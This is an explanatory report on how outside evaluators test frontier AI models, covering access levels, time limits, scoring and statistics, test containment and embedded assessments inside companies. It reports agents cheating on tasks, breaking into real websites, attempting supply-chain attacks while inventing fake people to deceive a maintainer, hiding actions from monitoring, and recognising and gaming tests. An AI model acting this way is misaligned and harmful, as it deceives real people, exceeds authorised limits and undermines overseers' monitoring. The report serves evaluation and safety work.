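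*Grey-box* access adds a partial view of the internals and some ways to change the model. One useful addition is *log-probabilities*. A model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) and then picking one. A black-box tester sees only the token it picked. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, a tester who asks 100 times has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). With log-probabilities, the tester can calculate how likely that answer is by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This takes far fewer runs, but it works only for wording the tester has thought of.

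Grey-box testers can also *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on their own examples. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses, and it matters most when the developer plans to publish the weights, because users can then fine-tune the model too. This level of access is riskier for the developer, because a tester can work out parts of the model's design from log-probabilities, and a leaked record of successful attacks would help real attackers. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic have given CAISI and UK AISI several versions of their safeguard filters, along with the filters' scores and known weaknesses.

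*White-box* access lets the tester read and alter everything the model computes. For example, a tester could record the model's *activations* (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) when it answers honestly and when it lies, then train a simple detector to tell the two apart. The detector might catch a model that hides an ability, even if the model's written reasoning looks innocent. White-box attacks have found harmful behaviours in open-weight models that prompting missed.

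It is less clear how well these methods work on the most capable closed models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. That began to change in November, when Goodfire agreed to study the internals of OpenAI's models, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. White-box access carries the greatest security risk, because a tester with enough of it might be able to reconstruct parts of the model, or even its weights.

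*Outside-the-box* access gives testers information they can't get by probing the model. Charnock and colleagues call this "model information" and divide it into training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. If a model fails a hacking task, the developer's transcripts might show that a tool was broken. They might also show that the developer reported results only with safeguards on, which would make the model look less dangerous than it is.

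Developers vary in how much of this they share. OpenAI once told METR only that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. A fuller arrangement would include complete reports and transcripts, and Brundage and colleagues would add staff interviews, governance records and information on how the company divides its computing power. Sharing more could reveal how the developer selects training data, which competitors would want to copy. A tester that works for several companies could also accidentally pass on what it has learned.

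One kind of access can't fully replace another. A tester with the entire training dataset could still miss a backdoor that would be easier to find by examining the model's internals.

Charnock and colleagues group access into three levels. AL1 is black-box access with basic information, and might suit a minor update. AL2 adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and details of the developer's own tests, for a model much more capable than the last one. AL3 adds white-box access and full internal reports, for cases where the release decision depends on the results. They match these levels to three standards in the EU's Code of Practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. The Code asks for "appropriate" access without defining the term, so a developer could interpret it differently.

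They also think AL2 is clearly within reach for frontier companies now. This seems right, because developers have already offered most of its parts to somebody. AL2 is a reasonable minimum for a major release.

Brundage and colleagues have a separate scale, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, for how much confidence an audit can give. AAL-1 describes the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-4 they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. The distinction between access and confidence matters because a tester can have white-box access to a model but no way to check that it is the one the company will release.

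### Deep access without giving away the weights

The main security risk is that a tester, or someone who hacks the tester, will copy something valuable. Developers can reduce that risk by controlling where the testing happens.

In the most controlled arrangement, testers work at the developer's offices. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for about three weeks. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both had escorts and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. Among other flaws, they found a way for AI agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, which testers who could only send prompts would have had little chance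 of finding.

On-site work is slow and takes up the developer's staff time, so it suits small teams. The developer can also show the most sensitive documents to only part of the team, under a stricter confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI model summarise material that is too sensitive to show anyone. That could help, but the testers would have to trust the summary.

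Remote access is more practical for large numbers of tests. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the tester works through a special interface that provides log-probabilities, fine-tuning or even activations. The tester cannot download the weights. Accounts can expire automatically, and each tester can see only what the job requires. The drawback is that the developer decides what the interface can do, so the contract should list the functions the tester needs.

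*Secure enclaves*, protected areas of a computer that let two parties use each other's secrets without seeing them, could eventually allow more access. For now, they require everyone to be online at once, and such privacy tools are still inefficient for very large computations.

The developer can also run the tests itself on the tester's instructions. A tester might send fine-tuning examples and questions, and get back the answers and a full log. This exposes very little of the model, so a developer might accept it for white-box methods it would otherwise refuse. But the developer sees the questions and controls the run, which brings back some of the problems of self-testing. Some of SecureBio's general practices would help. It doesn't share solutions or scoring information for its private tests, and it keeps a separate set of tasks that no outsider sees, to check whether a model does suspiciously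 better on the shared ones. A tester could also score the returned answers itself and repeat a sample of the questions through its own access.

Versions with safeguards turned off need careful handling under any of these arrangements, since a dishonest tester could use one to plan a real attack. In August 2026, OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. It also said it would give outside testers guidance and security measures for the riskier tests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Such requirements are reasonable, but a small non-profit may need help to meet them.

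The EU's draft rules on evaluations by the European Commission would go further than these voluntary arrangements by giving the Commission's evaluators access to the model's weights, which even AL3 doesn't require. The rules were still a draft when the Future of Life Institute described them in 2026, so developers and testers shouldn't yet treat them as settled law.

### How long the tests take

SecureBio agreed with OpenAI to test Astra in five business days. It got four, spread over six calendar days, and reduced the scope of its work, according to NPR's report on SecureBio's disclosure. AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, and the EU's Code also treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

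NPR doesn't name the tests SecureBio dropped, but SecureBio's earlier work on GPT-5.5 gives a good idea of what fits into a short window. SecureBio had that model for six weekdays, from April 2 to April 9, 2026, and ran four sets of biology questions, a test of whether the model refuses the right requests, and two sets of tasks for agents. Three experts with doctorates also spent about 22 hours in total talking to the model. They found that rewording a request could sometimes weaken a refusal, but SecureBio did not systematically test how easily a determined user could get past the safeguards, so it couldn't say whether the safeguards were robust.

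Four days are enough to run tests that already exist. A team could spend the first day connecting its tools, the next two running its standard questions and tasks while experts talk to the model, and the last reading transcripts. If a tool breaks on the second day, part of the work is lost. UK AISI, which also had limited time with Astra, completed four tests of how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning, but not the tests with agents that would have shown whether Astra could evade monitoring in practice.

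With ten days, the team could rerun failed tests, follow up strange results, adjust its prompts to the model and try known ways around the safeguards. It would probably still rely on existing methods, since Charnock and colleagues say evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new ones. With twenty days, the team could build a new test for an ability it hadn't expected, fine-tune the model and test it again, and check the version the developer is about to release. These rough estimates assume the model works from the first day.

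How much testing can be done depends on the size of the team as well as the length of access. Apollo Research is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months, or roughly 500 person-days. A minor update doesn't need that much work, but the figure shows how little testers can cover in a few days.

Outside testers often get little time with a model before its release. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and he expects this to get worse. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the companies' bargaining power. Testers who turn down a bad offer get no access at all, so most will accept it.

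Developers have reasons for keeping testing windows short. A longer test can delay a launch, and staff have to supervise the testers and answer their questions. Longer access to an unreleased model also increases the risk of a leak, especially if the model has no safeguards. The best technical reason is that the model keeps changing. If testers start 20 business days before launch, they may be working on a version that differs substantially from the one the public gets.

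Developers choose their own launch dates. On August 10, Help Net Security reported that OpenAI planned to have outsiders test Astra's hacking abilities, and OpenAI released the model on September 3. A tester who had started on the day of the report would have had 18 weekdays, nearly all of the recommended time. Staff time is a more serious constraint for small companies, and Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with the testers and using standard terms to shorten negotiations. Developers can also make up for some lost time by giving testers access to log-probabilities, which give more precise results from fewer runs.

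Splitting the testing window in two would solve much of the problem of a model that changes during testing. The testers could spend the first 15 days on a late checkpoint and its safeguards-off version, building their tests and looking for surprises. In the last five days, they would repeat the most important tests on the launch version and try to break its finished safeguards. The developer would have to keep the launch version unchanged for only a week. If the developer made large changes after the first stage, the testers would need more time.

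## Running the tests and reading the results

Once testers have access to a model for an agreed period, they turn a threat model into tasks, try to get the model's best performance on them, and repeat them enough times to draw conclusions. UK AISI's work on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, is a useful example because the institute ran the same test on two checkpoints and published both results.

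### One evaluation from start to finish

The threat model was an attacker who already has a way into a company's network and leaves an AI agent to take over the rest. Many hacking tests are *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the model breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But each exercise tests only a specific skill, and a real attacker has to get through many machines in the right order.

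UK AISI built The Last Ones, a *cyber range* (a simulated network for practising attacks). An attack on it has 32 steps, from first looking around to taking over the whole network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting steps makes it possible to compare models that never finish, such as one that always gets stuck at step 30 and one that always gets stuck at step 2.

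*Elicitation* means getting a model to show its full ability. UK AISI told Mythos Preview to attack, gave it network access and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The model was still making progress at that limit, so its score partly reflects the token limit UK AISI chose.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied this effect in up to 12 models and seven sets of tasks, including The Last Ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, they allowed 5 million tokens per attempt, compared with 64,000 in a typical published test. They had models summarise their earlier work when they ran out of room, and let them submit up to 999 answers. Larger token budgets helped a lot in hacking and mathematics, and newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets. Testing with a small budget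 can therefore miss much of the difference between an old model and a new one.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of performance against tokens used. The curve also connects the result to the threat model, since a petty criminal can afford only the token budgets at the low end and an intelligence agency can afford those at the high end.

In some test runs, the model learned after each answer whether it was right. That is fair for hacking, where an attacker usually finds out quickly whether a break-in worked, but it would be too generous for designing a pathogen, where nobody can immediately tell the model whether it is right.

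Testers can also take elicitation too far. If they keep changing the prompt until the score on a set of questions goes up, the prompt may suit only those questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside testers by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends dividing the questions into three groups. Testers experiment by hand on two to five questions, then adjust their prompts and settings on about 70 to 80 percent. They use the remaining 20 to 30 percent only for the final score and shouldn't look at them until they have finished adjusting.

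A single cyber range is harder to divide between development and final testing, so testers could develop their agent on capture-the-flag exercises and save the range for the final runs. The guide mostly leaves agent testing to other documents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will give agent testing particular attention in its next round of guidance.

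The guide recommends a few small runs before the full one to find bugs. Testers should compare the early scores with the developer's, because a faulty set-up can make a model perform worse than it should. They should also read transcripts, especially of failures, and keep complete logs with the exact model version and settings. If another AI model marks the answers, people should mark a sample too and check whether their marks agree with the model's.

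Testers also need a *human baseline*, a measure of how people do on the same task. UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. Without that figure, few readers could tell how long its 32 steps would take a person. But it is an estimate, and even when testers time real experts, a different group might be faster or slower.

UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a success proves that a model has an ability, so it sets a lower bound on what the model can do. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks an ability. Mythos Preview couldn't complete UK AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary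 office systems, so the result is little evidence of its skill with the industrial ones.

The conclusion also applies only to undefended networks. The range had no security staff trying to stop the attack, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

### What ten runs can establish

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. That was twice as many successes as a month earlier, but with so few runs the increase could easily be luck.

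The usual way to show this uncertainty is a 95 percent confidence interval, a range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The Wilson interval works well for small samples. If *p* is the observed success rate, *n* the number of runs and *z* = 1.96, the interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 3 successes in 10 runs, this gives 0.36 ± 0.25, or about 11 to 60 percent. For 6 in 10, it gives about 31 to 83 percent. An underlying success rate of 45 percent is well within both ranges.

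Intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so comparing the two results directly is better. The two checkpoints had nine successes between them. If they were equally good, chance alone would divide those successes at least this unevenly about 37 percent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small samples. Ten runs of each checkpoint therefore do not establish an improvement.

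If the true rates were 30 and 60 percent, testers would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, so 42 runs could use up to 4.2 billion tokens per checkpoint, which helps explain why UK AISI stopped at ten runs.

The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, while the older one never did. Even if the older checkpoint had ten attempts too, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five. But the newer checkpoint did better on both ranges, so it is probably better, though nobody can say by how much.

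A small improvement in a model could also greatly increase the number of runs it completes on a test like this. If an agent had to get through 32 independent steps without retrying, it would need to succeed at about 96 percent of steps to finish 30 percent of the time. At 98 percent, it would finish more than half the time. Real agents can retry, so these figures are only illustrative.

The number of runs testers need depends on what they want to know. One genuine success is enough to show that a model can complete an attack, but comparing two models takes dozens of runs, particularly for long tasks, where results vary a lot. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tests AI hackers on simulated networks, also found large differences between runs of the same system. UK AISI has released a tool called optstop that avoids unnecessary runs by stopping tests once their results are precise enough and continuing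 those that are still uncertain.

Testers need the most runs to detect rare failures. Suppose an agent does nothing forbidden in 300 runs. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, it would have about a 5 percent chance of a perfect record (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), so testers can't rule out a rate near 1 percent. At that rate, 30,000 runs by users would produce about 300 failures. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible failure rate after *n* runs without a failure is 3/*n*. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

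The rule also assumes that the test resembles real use. On September 9, 2026, OpenAI added a note to Astra's system card saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time in one test and Astra 0 percent. But on September 28, UK AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did.

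The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports such attacks in 29.2 percent of runs for Astra and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These runs had OpenAI's hacking filters switched off, so the rates don't describe the public product. The two models ranked in opposite orders on OpenAI's test and UK AISI's, and OpenAI's figures alone would have suggested that the problem had almost gone away. Both results could be correct, because each test gave the models a different opportunity to misbehave.

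### How scoring changes a result

A score also depends on decisions that readers seldom see. SecureBio gave Astra 61.6 percent on a biology test called World Class Bio. Infobae (2026) reports that OpenAI corrected this to 59.2 percent in the system card on October 30, 2026, because Astra had been able to search the web during the test and the models in the comparison had not. The 2.4-point difference is small, but it would matter if two models had close scores or if a score was just above a safety threshold. The mistake was to compare scores from different settings. Either setting can be right, because a test with web search is closer to what a real user could do, while one without it shows what the model knows.

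How testers count refusals can matter more. On OpenAI's test of biological-weapons knowledge, Astra's score could be anywhere from 63 to 90 percent because of refusals. On the day of the correction, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a version for approved life-science organisations that has the same weights but refuses less. It scored 78.3 percent, or 85 percent with refusals counted as correct. OpenAI's 80 percent threshold for "High" capability is still within that range, but the range is now about 7 points wide instead of 27.

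Cheating is harder to score. UK AISI defines it as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden action to achieve the task's goal, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). For example, a model might find a file of answers the testers left behind or look up the solution online. Every model UK AISI tested on hacking tried to cheat at least some of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of tests.

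METR had to decide how to count such runs when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50 percent, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though it may need much less time than the expert.

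To find the time horizon, testers give a model tasks of many lengths and fit a curve to its results. A simple curve is P(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where P is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, and *b* controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs with cheating. Counting such runs as failures lowers a time horizon estimate, counting them as successes raises it, and excluding them usually gives a figure in between.

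The gap is so wide because small changes in results on the longest tasks move the curve a long way. If *b* is 0.6 and a model succeeds on 55 percent of ten-hour tasks, its time horizon is about 14 hours. If the testers also count some runs with cheating as successes and the success rate rises to 80 percent, the time horizon becomes about 100 hours, even though nobody has given the model a 100-hour task.

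UK AISI has a similar problem with its time horizons, which it measures at an 80 percent success rate. Only six of its shorter hacking tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though UK AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over the years. UK AISI also has actual expert times for only a little over a third of the tasks and uses estimates for the rest. The tests can show that the model's time horizon is long, but they can't measure how long it is.

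No single way of counting cheating is right for every purpose. A model that finds the answer file has shown little about whether it could do the task, but one that gets in through a real security flaw the testers overlooked has shown the skill they wanted to measure, and a real attacker wouldn't care that the route was against the rules. Testers should choose a main scoring rule before they see the results. They should also publish the results under the alternative rules alongside the main one, because when those results range from 11 to 270 hours, the range is more informative than any single number in it.

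### When the model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It matters because a model might behave well only when it thinks it is in a test, or score low on purpose to look less dangerous.

Models have plenty of clues that they are being tested, such as a company that doesn't exist or an oddly tidy set of files, and these clues are difficult to hide. In April 2026, UK AISI published an experiment in which it put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified UK AISI by name, worked out who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

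The most direct way to look for evaluation awareness is to read the model's chain of thought. Since a large test can produce thousands of transcripts, testers search them for revealing phrases or have another model flag suspicious passages, then check a sample by hand. OpenAI measures what it calls "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. OpenAI uses the term "oversight gaming" for cases where the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test is meant to show. The distinction is useful because a model can mention that it is probably in a test and then do the task exactly as it would have done anyway.

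However, as the International Network's guide warns, a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it. The guide says that measuring this unspoken awareness is still an open research problem. The problem may be getting worse, because Astra's chain of thought reveals less than GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

Testers can also run the same task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with as many removed as possible. If the model behaves better when the signs are there, the original result overstated how well it behaves. If it behaves the same, the signs they removed probably made no difference, but it may still be reacting to signs they missed. With white-box access, testers could look in the model's activations for evidence that it recognises a test, but they would first need reliable examples of it doing so.

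Evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested, reduces the value of a good result. Suppose testers see no forbidden actions in 300 runs, but in 200 of them the model writes that it is probably in a test. Only the other 100 are decent evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. The highest plausible failure rate rises from about 1 percent to about 3 percent, and even that is optimistic, because the model may have recognised some of the 100 as tests without saying so. Testers who report a clean result should therefore also report how often the model mentioned being tested.

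Bad results are more reliable than good ones, because a model that does something dangerous in a test has shown it can. But a test can overstate the danger, since a model that thinks it is in a game might do things it would refuse to do to real people. Such a model could still cause harm if it mistakes a real situation for a game, as happened in 2026.

### Keeping the test contained

People who test models for dangerous abilities often switch off a model's safeguards and tell it to attack something, so they need to be sure it can reach only what they built for the test. In 2026, several testers found that the models they were testing could reach much more.

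In one case, Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, told models in a capture-the-flag exercise that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. The exercise's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. According to OpenAI (2026), a model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise, and used login details it found there. OpenAI says this took no great skill.

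UK AISI's case was more worrying. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, its agents took actions against real people and organisations during a test on two cyber ranges. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, the institute found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

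Of the 122 runs, 10 included misbehavior by an AI agent. Nine of these involved Mythos 5, which took part in 43 runs, and one involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in 35. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent. For these reasons, 10 in 122 should not be read as the rate at which AI agents misbehave.

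UK AISI had deliberately turned on internet access so that agents could download tools, and turned off the developers' hacking filters. The agents didn't break out of their sandbox. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe that it couldn't solve the task without going outside the intended limits, but agents sometimes went out of bounds even with the right instructions. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack but didn't say how they could use the internet. UK AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. General security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the third day after the activity began, and UK AISI then stopped the runs within about an hour.

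UK AISI calls the evidence mixed on how far the agent thought the situation was fictional. This makes little difference for containment, because the maintainer was real whatever the agent believed.

Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also reached real organisations during evaluations in 2026. OpenAI says Irregular has reported related incidents involving other developers in the same testing environment, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes a growing number of such disclosures. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the same summer.

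Most of the mistakes were ordinary, so testers can prevent many of them. The checklist below draws on what UK AISI and OpenAI have said about these cases, with some additions.

- Keep the internet off unless the test needs it, and have someone justify each exception in writing. If agents need tools, copy the tools into the test environment beforehand.
- If some access is necessary, allow only a short list of addresses and block everything else.
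- Before loading the model, try to reach the outside world from inside the test environment. A setting that says "offline" is not enough.
- Give fictional targets names and addresses that can't belong to anyone.
- Keep real passwords and accounts out of the environment, and stop one agent from finding what another has left behind.
- Write down what the agent may and may not do, including that it must not contact or deceive people outside the test. Don't rely on the model to obey.
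- Have someone complete the task by the intended route, using exactly the instructions the agent will get.
- Watch the test while it runs, with automatic blocking of out-of-scope actions and a person on duty who can stop everything.
- Agree with the developer beforehand on what will stop the test, whom to notify and how quickly.
- Repeat these checks for each more capable model, and search the logs afterwards for anything the monitoring missed.

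Testers can easily neglect to check the task itself. On July 7, three weeks before it discovered its incident, UK AISI published an exercise in which its engineers used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its research platform. That is a good idea, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal that an agent's instructions made the task look impossible.

UK AISI also says that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and was too slow to reconsider. Other testers could easily make the same mistake, because a set-up that has worked safely for a year seems proven, even though it has been safe only with the models they tried.

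Containment makes tests less realistic. A human attacker can search the internet and download new tools, so a model without internet access may look less capable than it would be in a criminal's hands. UK AISI hopes to keep most of the realism with finer controls on what agents can reach. Testers could also build a copy of the parts of the internet an attacker would use, with simulated maintainers and websites. UK AISI's September test of Astra was a full simulation that put no real project at risk, and it still produced unsanctioned attacks in over a quarter of runs.

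All this takes time, which testers with only a few days may not have. They can build and check the environment before the model arrives, using an older model to find faults. If they can't contain a test in time, they should leave it out and say so in their report.

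## Letting evaluators work inside the company

The tests described so far begin when a developer hands over a model. In an *embedded assessment*, outside evaluators work inside the company, usually in its offices and on its laptops. They can examine internal systems, read documents and question staff. Other industries already have similar inspectors. For example, the US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. The first embedded assessment at a frontier AI company took place in March 2026.

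### Why testing the final model can be too late

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper led by the research organisation GovAI, makes the case for letting evaluators work inside the company. Developers use their most capable models internally to write code, run experiments and help train other models. An agent doing this work may be able to reach model weights or start a training run, often with fewer restrictions than the public product. If it misbehaves, it can do damage before anyone has tested a release version. Some models never get a pre-release test because the company keeps them for its own use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were internal models taking part in an internal test.

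Training can also cause problems that are harder to see by the time it ends. In *reinforcement learning*, a developer gives a model practice tasks and rewards it for good results. If the grading has a loophole, the model can learn to exploit it instead of doing the task. Its chain of thought may show this clearly halfway through training but no longer show it by the end, because the model has learned to describe its plans differently or has stopped writing them down. While OpenAI was training o3, the rate at which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent. A tester with only the final checkpoint could measure the final rate but wouldn't know it had risen, and so couldn't look for the part of training that caused the increase.

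Other risks come from the company's procedures. Software might correctly flag a dangerous action by an agent, but that achieves little if nobody reads the flag for a week. Evaluators could not discover this delay by prompting the model.

A final test still catches a lot. If the released model can help someone make a pathogen, that ability is in the final checkpoint, whatever happened during training. The public also can't misuse a model before its release unless someone steals the weights. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside assessments of GPT-5 that covered hacking, planning laboratory work, long autonomous tasks and deception. The GovAI paper says that tests before release are still important and usually require only the ability to send prompts.

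The evidence on hidden misbehaviour is mixed. Anthropic's automated tests found no severe misalignment in its reward-seeking model Hacker-Opus, but the same checkpoint was very willing to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. This supports the view that standard tests miss some misbehaviour. But the simulation also tested a saved checkpoint, so outsiders could have run it without working inside the company.

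Evaluators can also examine internal models without working inside the company. For METR's Frontier Risk Report, four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically whether or not a release was due, which addresses much of the timing problem.

A company's live systems are much harder to examine from outside. METR described one weakness it found at Anthropic as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. Anthropic could have built a copy of the system for remote testers, but the testers would have had trouble checking that it matched the original, which changes all the time. The case for working inside is therefore strongest when evaluators are testing internal agents and the procedures that control them, and weakest when they are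 testing for misuse by the public.

Evaluators working inside a company can still miss problems by examining the wrong systems. METR's evaluator spent March 2026 examining Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. Anthropic later disclosed three break-ins by models whose test environments it had wrongly connected to the internet.

### What an inside position costs

An evaluator who spends months in a company's offices gets to know the staff and may start to share their assumptions. The evaluator may also want a job there. GovAI suggests that colleagues outside the company should regularly review the embedded team's findings, which would help more with the shared assumptions than with the wish for a job.

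Evaluators inside a company learn more, but they may be able to publish little of it. They can overhear conversations or see projects unrelated to their work, so the company has less control over what they find out. This is a particular concern with METR, which has worked inside two rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI.

The company also takes a legal risk. Courts can order firms to hand over reports by outside investigators, as happened to the bank Capital One after a data breach. If assessments are voluntary, only the companies that allow them create evidence that could be used against them. GovAI suggests that evaluators agree to warn the company about any such demand, where the law allows it, and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential.

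Embedded work also takes evaluators away from testing other models before release. This could be a serious loss, because the organisations are small.

### The September pledges and the first agreements

In a pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the company's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research ran a pilot at OpenAI that summer.

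On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a much larger commitment in an essay arguing that AI companies should slow down. He said Anthropic would host outside evaluators and give them "ongoing access", desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessment teams. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" the same day. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea but warned against letting a few organisations control oversight.

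Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on minimum conditions. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The letter asks companies to give evaluators the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and to let them talk to staff one to one. It also asks each company to host several evaluation organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree. This would help readers, who can't easily tell whether a single team inside a company has missed something.

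Anthropic announced its first partner on the day the letter came out. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will test models and their safeguards and assess *alignment*, meaning whether models act as their developer intends. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Many details were still undecided.

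According to AFP, Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, although it thinks funding should eventually come from a common pool or from governments. The letter rules out direct payment only if the payment depends on the findings, but it also says evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the company. Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it would have trouble meeting this condition if selling Anthropic's models is a large part of that work.

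In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a company risk report. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute in public. METR is in the third tier, with employee-like access and publication rights similar to those of the second.

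OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and *reward hacking* (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and has a preliminary agreement to assess the company's monitoring again.

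According to ITPro, the fourth organisation, Goodfire, will publish findings from its analysis of models during training, but the analysis is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This sounds more like help with research than an independent assessment. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

### Seven choices in planning an assessment

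*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* divides the planning into seven questions. They are scope, information, duration, timing, terms, public disclosure and escalation.

The paper recommends that evaluators examine at least three areas: how well the company monitors its internal agents, what prevents those agents from reaching things they shouldn't, and whether models are aligned throughout training and use. To test the second, evaluators could tell a capable model to try to escape from one of the company's real sandboxes, then see whether it succeeds and how long the company takes to notice. GovAI knows of no trial of this kind of assessment. This is a serious gap because several of the 2026 incidents involved agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have been able to.

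GovAI recommends that evaluators get information from systems, people and documents so that they can check each against the others. For example, a policy might require a person to read every serious warning about an agent, while the logs show that software discards some warnings first. An engineer could then explain that someone added the filter to reduce the workload. GovAI also wants evaluators to see what comparable employees see, and wants the company to give a specific reason for refusing any request.

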